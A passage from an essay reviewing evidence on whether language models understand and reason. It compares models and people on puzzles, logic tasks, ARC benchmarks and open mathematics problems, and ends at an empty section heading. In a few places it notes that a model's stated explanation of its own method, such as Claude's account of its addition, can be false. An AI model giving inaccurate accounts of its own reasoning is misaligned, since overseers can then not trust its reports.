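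In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium length, but beyond a certain length accuracy fell to zero with or without it. Near that point the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better on the Tower of Hanoi when the prompt included the method for solving it. Claude could solve the five-disc version, which takes 31 moves, but not a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11. The researchers suspected that Claude had rarely seen the latter in its training data.

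The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, by Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as his co-author and later said that the paper had started as a joke. Two of its objections were serious. First, the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution because the boat was too small, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving them. Second, the models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens for the whole answer. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with fifteen discs takes 32,767 moves, which leaves fewer than two tokens per move. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that would print the moves, models could write one.

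The first objection disposes of those river-crossing results. The second explains the failures with fifteen discs, but not those with eight or ten, since 255 or even 1,023 moves would fit within the limit. Those might come from nothing worse than occasional slips. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.999, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$0.999^{\,2^N - 1},$$

which is 97% with five discs, 77% with eight, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. The score collapses, but the model is using the same method throughout and is exactly as careful on every move. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzle got longer.

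Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried to settle the argument in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that length was no longer a problem, but the models still had trouble at around eight discs. Models could solve river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers, provided the puzzles had a solution. These long puzzles may be easier than they sound, because with a big enough boat the same few crossings repeat.

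The Apple result still shows that a model can be given the correct method and fail to carry it out reliably for a few hundred steps. A good explanation of a method is therefore not proof that the model will follow it. But the failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the method, especially if it can write the method as a working program.

### The right grid and the wrong rule

The tests so far mostly compare answers. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues also asked models to state their rules. They used puzzles in the format of the ARC-AGI competitions, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair turns into the second, and applies the same change to a new grid. Each puzzle tests a simple idea, such as inside and outside or top and bottom.

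When the grids were presented as text, some models produced the correct grid about as often as people did. But the rules they gave were much less likely to express the intended idea, and often relied on surface features of the examples. The text represents each colour as a digit. If the intended rule is to keep the innermost shape, and that shape happens to have the highest digit in each example, a model could pick the shape with the highest digit and still produce the correct grid.

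When the grids were shown as pictures, the models got far fewer right, but they often described the intended rule and then failed to apply it. If Beger and colleagues had judged the models only by their answer grids, they would have given them too much credit on the text puzzles and too little on the picture puzzles.

However, a model's stated rule may not be the one it used, as Claude's false account of its own addition showed. A model might pick the innermost shape for the right reason but explain its choice in terms of digits, or the reverse. A safer test would be to give the model a new grid on which the two rules give different answers.

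### Failures that hide competence and successes that don't show it

Several failures in these tests had causes unrelated to the ability in question. GPT-4 lost its place in the shuffled alphabet, and the river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Qwen sometimes used all 4,096 of its allowed tokens on thinking and never answered. A worse procedure may also override the right one within a model, as in the models that couldn't balance brackets.

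Successes are harder to check, because a tester can block only the shortcuts that occur to them. Replacing a text's words with nonsense, for example, may not stop a model from recognising it. When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced nearly every content word in the first verse of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky" with BLANK, models could still identify the poem from what was left, such as "and the", "did" and "in the". They also tried a nonsense version of a published passage on American law. Gemini correctly restored the principle that federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but it wrote about cigarette labels where the original had hearing aids. Because no model produced the hearing aids, they concluded that the models were reconstructing the passage rather than retrieving it. That is plausible, but a model that had partly memorised the passage would produce much the same result.

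Testing can make a new rule familiar. Zimmerman and colleagues developed their languages by trying them out on ChatGPT, and weeks later it seemed to have retained a fragment of one. They think it very unlikely that any of this material reached the models they finally tested. But published tests end up on the internet, and then in the training data of later models. A model that does well on base-9 arithmetic today may have learned the general method of carrying, or may just have been trained on a lot more base-9 arithmetic.

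The two errors therefore call for different remedies. If a model fails, the tester can remove the extra demands one by one and see whether the failure goes away. If a model succeeds, the tester has to think of another shortcut that would explain the success and build a case where that shortcut gives the wrong answer. Testers can never quite rule out every shortcut, but each new case the model passes makes the remaining ones less plausible. When a model translates an invented sentence into digits without a mistake, it is hard to say what shortcut it could have used.

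### Size, thinking and further training

None of these experiments isolates the effect of size. In *GSM-Symbolic*, the smaller models generally lost more accuracy, but their training also differed from that of the larger ones. Zimmerman and colleagues found that settings with more parameters did slightly worse on average. They call this comparison exploratory, and it deserves no weight on this point because it covers only five settings, two of which use the same network, and the size it gives for the largest model is based on a rumour.

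The effect of thinking is clearer. Qwen's median score on the digit language was 0.65 with thinking and at most 0.06 without it. The weights were identical, so neither size nor training can explain the difference. The network already had what it needed to follow the rule, but Qwen had to write out intermediate steps to use it. Testing Qwen only without thinking would have underestimated what it could do.

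Further training can have a similar effect. Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, reports preliminary tests in which models had to write grammatical but meaningless sentences, like Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Models trained only to predict text could write something implausible, such as "A cat barks at the dog", but struggled to write anything meaningless. They seemed to gain this ability after extra training on a small set of instructions and answers, none of which involved judging grammar. That training can hardly have taught the models the difference between grammar and meaning, so it probably let them use a difference they had already learned.

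Zimmerman and colleagues suggest something similar for their own results. They think models may be held back less by what they know than by poor control over which learned pattern determines the next word. If so, more text alone wouldn't necessarily help, but practice at choosing the right pattern might.

But training on reasoning doesn't close every gap. Mancoridis and colleagues tested DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, and its ordinary model, V3, which were trained further from the same base network in different ways. R1 contradicted itself less, scoring 0.04 compared with 0.13 for V3, and was slightly better at recognising examples of a concept. It was no better at writing examples and worse at editing them, failing 52% of the time compared with 36% for V3.

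## The same tests given to people

The parity argument depends on human competence being much like a model's, resting on familiar patterns and failing when a pattern conflicts with a rule. It challenges the impression that a model lacks something people have when it explains a rhyme scheme and then writes lines that don't rhyme. Psychologists were testing people on conflicts between patterns and rules decades before large language models existed, and people often followed the pattern.

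### Judging an argument by its conclusion

Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. Many people will agree that some students must therefore write essays. If the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, far fewer will agree that some students must be professors. The two arguments have the same form, and neither is valid, because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. People accept the essay argument more readily because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists call this a content effect, and it can be very large. Jonathan Evans and colleagues found in 1983 that people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

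Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in five models, including GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, 2024). They wrote new problems because the models may have trained on the classic ones. They also gave the problems to 625 people in the United Kingdom, who each answered one question from each of three tasks, and later recruited another 360.

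The easiest task was to complete sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then", where the right answer is that seas are smaller than puddles. People and models nearly always got these right, and their accuracy didn't clearly depend on whether the sentence was believable.

Another task used 96 arguments like the one about students. Half had believable conclusions and half had unbelievable ones, and each half was split equally between valid and invalid arguments. People and all five models were more accurate when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. Their main mistake was to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable. The models also tended to get the same arguments wrong as people did, and their confidence was lower on the arguments that took people longer.

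If being swayed by a believable conclusion shows that a model has no grasp of logic, it shows the same about most people. But people and most of the models were also sensitive to whether the conclusion followed from the premises. The exceptions were the smaller PaLM 2 and Chinchilla, which relied mainly on content. Larger models were generally more accurate, though not always less biased.

The experiment also relies on the distinction that some defenders of parity want to give up. Lampinen and colleagues could measure how much belief affected the answers only because they could change whether a conclusion was believable without changing whether it followed from the premises.

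Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the resemblance. Models may have copied bad reasoning from the people who wrote their training text. Or people and models may each have learned that believability is a useful guide, since most of what they come across is both familiar and true. If the models copied, the resemblance comes from the text and isn't evidence that people and models reason in similar ways. The experiment's results fit both explanations, and the researchers suggest training models on altered text to find out which is right.

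### Four cards

The hardest task is one that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, someone must turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7, even though nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

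The same puzzle is easier when the rule is familiar. If each card stands for a person, and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, many more people see that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

Lampinen and colleagues made everyone choose exactly two cards. There are six possible pairs, so guessing is right a sixth of the time, and people overall did not do significantly better than that. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance, but only on realistic rules. Large models also did better on realistic rules. They generally outperformed people, and two beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

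But people and models made different mistakes. People often picked the two cards mentioned in the rule, or two cards from the same half of it, such as D and F. Models did this less and more often picked a number together with a card like F, which is irrelevant to the rule. This may be partly because people clicked on one card at a time while models had to name both at once. The models' mistakes also changed somewhat with the scoring method. Lampinen and colleagues first posted the study in 2022 as *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*. In the published version, they dropped "human-like" from the title and noted in the summary that people did much worse than large models on the card task and made different errors.

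This is a problem for sceptics who say that real reasoning ignores content, because hardly anyone reasons that way about the cards. In an earlier study, even academic mathematicians got fewer than half of the arbitrary versions right. A sceptic who fails a model for choosing the 3 is committing what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation", which is judging animals or machines against an exaggerated picture of what people can do.

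Defenders of the models can make the opposite mistake by judging people too quickly. The volunteers earned £2.50 for a task that most of them finished in under ten minutes, and those who spent longer on the cards did better. If models should have time to write out their steps before anyone decides what they can't do, people should have enough time too.

### Zippers and bicycles

People also understand less about ordinary objects than they think. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes how Rozenblit and Keil measured it. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener, on a scale from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism,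 read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again.

People rated their own understanding lower after they tried to explain it. One estimate from Rozenblit and Keil's data puts this illusion of understanding at about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. People overrated themselves more on mechanisms, such as how a zipper works, than on film plots or facts such as capital cities. They were fairly accurate about procedures such as cooking pasta. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may partly count what they could easily look up as something they know.

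Some of the fall in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than the discovery of a particular gap. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) found that people who had tried to explain how a zipper works also claimed to know less about how snow forms.

Drawings of bicycles are better evidence because they don't depend on self-assessment. In a British experiment, 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, added the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to a sketch. At least one mistake that would have seriously impaired the bicycle appeared in 44% of the drawings. Many people looped the chain around both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Poor drawing doesn't explain this, because 40% also made mistakes when they only had to choose the right picture out of four. Another group did no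 better after the experimenter told them to think about how a bicycle works. Among 68 keen cyclists, only 9% made a mistake in the drawing.

Almost everyone in these groups had learned to ride a bicycle. But someone who puts the chain around both wheels has missed what would happen if the front wheel turned, which is the sort of question Woodward thought a person with understanding could answer. If a confused account of the chain shows that a model doesn't understand bicycles, it shows the same about a large share of the public.

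The illusion of explanatory depth shows that people understand less than they think, not that understanding is the same as familiarity. When people try to explain how a zipper works and then lower their rating of how well they understand it, they are distinguishing between the two.

### What the language areas of the brain do

People can also read a sentence without taking in what it means. "More people have been to Russia than I have" sounds fine until one asks what is being compared. *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* (Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proposes that the brain has a specialised language system that provides only shallow understanding by itself.

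The brain's language system responds when people hear, read or produce language, but not when they do arithmetic. It represents a sentence and its paraphrase in similar ways, so it isn't tied to particular words. Yet it responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sentence about walking a dog in the park. Casto and colleagues conclude that it holds knowledge of how people talk about things, and they compare it to early language models such as GPT-2. They argue that deep understanding requires the brain to send information from this system to other regions, which build models of minds, objects and places.

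Both sides can use this evidence. A defender of parity can point out that part of the human brain seems to do roughly what the sceptic says a language model does, and that this is often enough for small talk. A sceptic can answer that people also have the other regions. Severe damage to the language areas can leave a person's knowledge and reasoning intact, so a person can lose one ability and keep the other. That counts against the claim that the two were never distinct.

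This doesn't imply that a language model has only shallow understanding. The Othello network was trained only on lists of moves, yet it kept track of the board and used it to choose moves, so a network can represent where things are without a separate region that receives visual input. Casto and colleagues also present their account as a hypothesis to test, and they acknowledge that some earlier findings on how language activates the sensory and motor systems have failed to replicate.

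### Giving both sides the same help

Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who can't solve a maths problem in her head but solves it at once with pen and paper. She had the competence all along, but working in her head limited her performance. If a comparison gives people an aid like pen and paper and gives the model no equivalent, the difference in their scores reflects the test conditions as well as competence.

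The dispute about nested sentences shows how much practice can affect a comparison between people and language models. In "The keys that the man who the guards trust holds are rusty", a reader has to match "trust" to the guards, "holds" to the man and "are" to the keys. Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported in 2022 that people beat language models on hard sentences of this kind, but only the people had practiced. When Andrew Lampinen put a few worked examples in the models' prompts in 2023, the models did as well as the people had, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

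A handful of example sentences can't teach English grammar to a network that doesn't already have it. The examples could have given the models a pattern to copy, but the people's training could have done that too. The original result was therefore poor evidence that people have a grammatical competence that models lack.

People can seem unable to do a reasoning task when they are only unwilling. Scott Alexander quotes an interview in which the Soviet psychologist Luria told an Uzbek peasant that all bears are white where there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears there were. The man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about what he hadn't seen. Alexander takes such answers as a sign that people acquire formal logic from their culture. But the man added that if someone of 60 or 80 had seen a white bear there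 and told him about it, that person could be believed. So he could reason from a hypothetical, and may have seen no point in accepting a stranger's premises.

In 2022, Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions that Gary Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of GPT models. She got 73% right, while GPT-3 had got 63%. Alexander argued that five-year-olds have the same parts of the brain as adults but do the same things less well, and that GPT-3's mistakes might likewise reflect a weaker ability rather than a missing one.

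One child's answers are very little evidence. If there had been thirty questions, the gap would have been three answers, and a different child might have closed or doubled it. Marcus also wrote the questions to catch out a language model, so they are not a fair sample of what either the child or the model could do. Alexander and Marcus disagreed about whether bigger models would answer such questions easily, as the child almost certainly will when older, and even a tie would not have settled that.

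### Fewer words, fewer examples

People learn a language from far less text than a large model does. Imagine a child who hears three words a second, day and night, until her fifth birthday. She will have heard

$$3 \times 86{,}400 \times 365 \times 5 \approx 470 \text{ million}$$

words, and no real child hears nearly that many. The modern model in Morris and colleagues' example had 15 trillion tokens of training text. That is roughly ten trillion words, or about 20,000 times as many. Lampinen and colleagues admit that this limits their own comparison, because nobody knows whether a model with a human amount of text would show the same content effects.

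The comparison is a little unfair because the model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages from those trillions of words. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, reviews evidence that models can learn the hierarchical structure of sentences from about as much text as a child could plausibly encounter. He thinks it is still uncertain what linguists can learn from such models about how children learn. But if the evidence holds up, learning basic grammar is not the reason large models need so much text.

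Defenders of parity also reply that counting words leaves out most of a person's training. Evolution had been shaping brains for hundreds of millions of years before the child was born, and she has spent five years seeing, handling objects and moving around. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the child started from nothing, but it doesn't make the two kinds of learning equal. There is also no agreed way to convert what a child sees into tokens. Children who are born blind also learn to talk, so sight can't account for the whole difference.

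Evolution can't have given people English, which is much too recent, but it may have given them a readiness to look for general rules. People would then inherit this readiness, while a network has to acquire it from varied examples. That would explain the difference between them, but the difference would remain.

People also seem to need only one or two examples of a new rule. In Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles, one was usually enough, even with a shuffled alphabet. But people bring years of practice with puzzles and alphabets, so the fair comparison is with how a model uses the examples in its prompt, not with its whole training. The difference is then smaller, since a few examples were enough for models to catch up with people on nested sentences, and GPT-4 could solve the shuffled-alphabet puzzles once a program did the counting.

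People also aren't always quick to take up a new rule. Even after Wason explained to some of his subjects, with examples, that they shouldn't assume his rule also held in reverse, very few of them got the cards completely right.

### Explaining without doing

Most of the people who drew impossible bicycles could ride a real one. People very often can't explain things they can do, whereas models often can't do things they can explain. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to rhyme. A person who can explain that scheme can usually write a poem that follows it, even if the poem is bad.

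The illusion of explanatory depth doesn't remove this difference. When someone who overrates their knowledge of zippers tries to explain how one works, the poor explanation reveals the problem, whereas a model with potemkin understanding explains the concept well and goes wrong later, when someone relies on it.

But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give their tasks to people, and the dispute about nested sentences is a reason not to assume how such a comparison would turn out.

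It is therefore chauvinism to deny that a model can reason because believable conclusions sway it or because it gets Wason's cards wrong, unless one also denies that most people can reason. It is also chauvinism to fail a model on nested sentences after giving only the people some practice. People and models make different mistakes on the cards, and this difference may well persist in a fairer test, but it would show only that they work differently. Models also train on far more text than people encounter, but that difference concerns how a learner gets to a result. It matters more if a model can explain a rule but can't use it, because understanding has to be usable in new cases. This is the difference that most needs testing on people.

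## Performance on new problems as models grow

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of sentences that GPT-2 had finished badly. It gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two, and Creole as the fluent language of someone who grew up in Mykonos. Marcus concluded that training on huge amounts of text had given GPT-2 only superficial and unreliable knowledge, and that researchers should consider other approaches. He later said that such systems lacked "cognitive models of the world". If he was right, and greater size doesn't supply those models, bigger systems should keep making similar mistakes.

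### Old mistakes and new ones

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* (2022), Scott Alexander gave the same sentences to an advanced version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right of the nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict one is. He then tried six from a second list, which Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had compiled to show the original GPT-3's failures. In one of these, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice and drinks it. The original GPT-3 had continued, "You are now dead." The newer version had the person take a sip to find out whether the grape juice had ruined the drink. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of six and predicted that bigger models would soon fix most mistakes of this sort. He added that this didn't prove Marcus wrong, since an improved ELIZA could fix every complaint about the old one and still have nothing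 like human intelligence.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that the models had improved but saw "zero qualitative change". He thought the newer ones just had more data about how people string words together. He also relayed Davis's objection that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, and so couldn't have noticed questions that only the new model got wrong.

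Retesting a model only on the questions it failed can exaggerate improvement, because these models choose their words partly at random. A model with an even chance on every question would fail about half of a long list. On a rerun of only those failures, it would pass about half without having improved. When Davis ran the full set, he found a much smaller gain than he had expected, and some regressions.

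The sampling problem mattered less with the next model, GPT-4. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports that it answered all fifteen questions correctly. The questions had been on the internet for years by then, so GPT-4 may have trained on them. One reader changed a couple of them and found that GPT-4 did just as well, which is weak evidence against memorisation.

Marcus had also offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined because he expected they would. If both sides predict that old mistakes will disappear and new ones will appear, neither event can settle their disagreement. To settle it, they needed to choose a class of problems in advance and use new examples from it in each test.

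In 2022, Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor bet on whether image models would learn to draw five prompts correctly, such as an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. Vitor thought that drawing exactly what a description says requires "an actual internal world model". The best image model of the time tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right in June 2025.

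Marcus conceded the bet in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, but pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years. He asked the same model to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In the first attempt, the person had two arms, which looks like a familiar pattern overriding the instruction. But the bear had two heads, which is neither familiar nor what Marcus asked for, so the model had apparently followed the instruction only in part. Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

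### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. They collected many examples. The small versions of GPT-3, for instance, did very poorly at arithmetic such as three-digit addition, but the score rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Such a jump can look like a shift from statistical competence to understanding.

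Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right with probability $p$ then scores

$$p^5,$$

which is 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 33% when it is 0.8 and 77% when it is 0.95. The model might improve steadily on each digit while its score stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the GPT-3 models improved gradually.

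Neither result reveals much about understanding. In the small network that learned modular addition, the test score jumped even though the network's internals changed gradually. A smooth curve is also ambiguous, because the model could be making fewer slips with one general method or adding more narrow rules. The model's mistakes would be more informative than the curve. A model that uses a general method for carrying but sometimes slips should make mistakes across all sorts of sums, whereas one that relies on many narrow rules should keep failing on the same combinations of digits.

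The scoring argument weakens one sceptical inference, that a model which scores zero has no ability at all. But an answer with four of five digits correct is still not much use to someone who needs the sum.

### Learning a game without instructions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the coloured-grid puzzles called ARC, argued that scores on particular tasks don't measure intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce almost any level of skill. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it has had.

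Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that a program able to beat a grandmaster would also be able to decide that chess was boring and that it would rather write poetry. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 but couldn't play checkers. People had overestimated how much general intelligence excellent chess requires, and they could be wrong about other tasks too, so skill at a particular task may be a poor measure of general intelligence.

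Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which was meant to keep practice on other puzzles from helping much. In *H-ARC* (2024), Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people solved about 64% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Language models grew enormously between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, but their scores rose only from 0% to about 5%. In December 2024, o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, scored 76%. By 2026 the best models scored about 98%.

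A very small model can also do well. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that a transformer with 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data, solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and solving together took about four hours on a single processor. The model did better than the average person in LeGris's study, but it can do nothing else, and it solved only about 17% of the harder ARC-AGI-2. By Chollet's definition it isn't very intelligent, because it had trained for exactly this sort of puzzle, and a puzzle with a new rule can still be a familiar kind of problem.

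ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. About 500 members of the public tried the games before release, and people can solve all of them. The best model at release scored 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same basic conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

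ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, also compared Astra's number of moves on each level with the median among people who finished that level. Under more favourable conditions, Astra used fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. The median excludes people who gave up, which makes it slightly harder for Astra to beat.

This answers the common complaint that machine learning needs far more experience than a person does. ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to keep distinguishing people from AI. But moves within a game are only part of Astra's experience. Its training included an unknown amount of practice on other tasks, perhaps including similar games, and Chollet's definition counts that practice too. People also cost much less. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's runs cost between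 $17,000 and $50,000 for the whole set.

Astra's notes are better evidence of how it played than its score. In one game with levers of adjustable length, it wrote down the level, the rotation of a hub and the length of each part, then planned a sequence of moves, such as extending one part to 3 and retracting another to 2. ARC Prize describes these notes as a compact symbolic model of the game, in a shorthand that Astra invented as it played. In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote a route finder, added combat rules, then modelled the patrols' movements and used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

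A model's account of its own method can be false, as Claude's account of its addition was. Astra's notes are harder to dismiss, because Astra had to rely on them later in the game, and a program that finds a route uses the rules written in it. Astra could also predict what moving a lever would do before moving it, which is Woodward's test on a small scale. ARC Prize adds that leading models' play tends to be all or nothing. Once they work out how a game operates, they usually finish it about as efficiently as people do. That looks more like finding a rule than slowly improving guesses, at least in games this simple.

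### One model, two scores

The same Astra model scored 99.9% when ARC Prize replaced the standard harness with the provider's. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and sends back its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

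| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In July, OpenAI noticed that its GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at the ARC-AGI-3 games, even though the model had, by the company's account, proved a longstanding conjecture in graph theory. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol solved all six levels of that game once it could keep its reasoning and compress the conversation.

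Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference between its best scores can't come from a difference in what it learned in training. It could work out the games, but in the standard harness it often failed to retain what it had worked out. It scored higher in the provider's harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning.

The provider's harness seems fairer for comparisons with people, because people also keep their train of thought between moves. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. It also tests a useful skill, since a system working on a long project needs to write notes it can use later. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as people do, and thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the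 standard harness too.

Astra scored 99.9% with its provider's harness and 62.7% with the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Many reports mistakenly compared it with the 99.9%. There is also less evidence about how Astra achieved the higher score, because ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the provider's harness preserves.

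### Mathematics nobody had solved

An unsolved problem is a stronger test of novelty than one whose answer somebody has written down. FrontierMath Tier 4 is only partly such a test, because its problems are research-level but the people who wrote them knew the answers. The best score was about 5% when it came out in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims 98%, and Epoch AI, which runs the test, has since declared it saturated. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of the full FrontierMath collection. A computer checks only the final answers, and a correct answer doesn't guarantee a correct argument.

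In a test on 68 open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two within a fixed budget. These solutions refute the claim that a model can only repeat known results, but the success rate was 3%. One can calculate that rate only because the testers chose the problems beforehand.

There is no such rate for OpenAI's larger collection. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), the company published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof that passes this check is almost certainly valid, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. OpenAI acknowledges that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and they remain unconfirmed until mathematicians have read them. Even if all 722 manuscripts are correct, the collection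 includes only successes, so it doesn't show how often the model fails.

A correct proof of an open problem can't have come from LOOK-UP's method, since no list can contain an answer that nobody had found, but it could have come from search. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules fitting the examples in an ARC puzzle. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. A system that can generate many attempts and check them automatically may succeed even when a single attempt would almost always fail.

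But blind search can't get far in mathematics. If a proof takes fifty steps, with twenty plausible choices at each, there are

$$20^{50} \approx 10^{65}$$

ways to proceed. Something has to pick out the promising ones, and it has to work on problems that nobody has solved. As with Levesque's book of sums, this rules out one crude method without showing what the model uses instead, which could be a grasp of the subject or a very good collection of hunches.

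The answer could also be a recombination of known ideas. Most mathematicians would be delighted to solve an old problem by combining two known methods in a new way, so it would be odd to hold this against a model. But novelty is hard to establish. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) describes a start-up that said its AI had invented a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two journalists asked Claude for the same thing and got something similar, and scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. Novelty is easier to establish for an open problem in mathematics because specialists would usually know if somebody had already solved it, though they may have missed a forgotten paper.

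### How much of the progress is due to size

None of these improvements came from size alone, though size probably contributed most to the early ones. GPT-3 had a similar design to GPT-2 but about a hundred times as many parameters, and it could do new things such as three-digit arithmetic. *The Scaling Hypothesis* treated this as a sign that larger networks would keep gaining abilities, as the argument from loss would suggest.

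The ARC scores don't fit that account. They barely moved while models grew between 2020 and 2024, then rose when companies trained models to reason at length. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2024 that larger models had been gaining less than their predecessors on hard tests (quoted in Willison 2024). He thought progress was continuing, and perhaps speeding up, because companies were also using more computation on models after training them.

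Much of the recent progress in reasoning, programming and computer use comes from reinforcement learning with checkable answers, according to Transformer. The model attempts problems in mathematics or code, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. A model trained this way can learn a step that appears nowhere in its training text, provided it happens to try the step and the program marks the result correct. The stochastic parrot claim was about systems that learned only from observed text, so it fits these models less well than it fitted GPT-3.

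The models' successes also don't support the claim that more text and more parameters are enough. Longer reasoning, notes and programs all raise scores without changing a model's weights, as they did for Qwen on the invented languages and for Astra in the games. OpenAI credits Astra to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months can't be attributed to any one of them.

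Size may still be necessary. Beren (2026) argues in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* that performance improves smoothly with scale only after researchers have removed other bottlenecks, such as poor data, an unsuitable objective or unstable training. On this view, reinforcement learning would be another thing to scale once it works, more than an alternative to scale. A large model also has more to draw on when it practises. To measure what size contributes, researchers would have to give models of different sizes the same practice, reasoning time and tools, and companies rarely publish such comparisons for their best models.

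Training with a checker helps most where answers can be checked, as in mathematics, code and games with fixed rules. Models trained this way will probably be weaker at tasks whose answers are harder to check, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a puzzling patient, which might remain uncertain for months.

### Where the disputants stand

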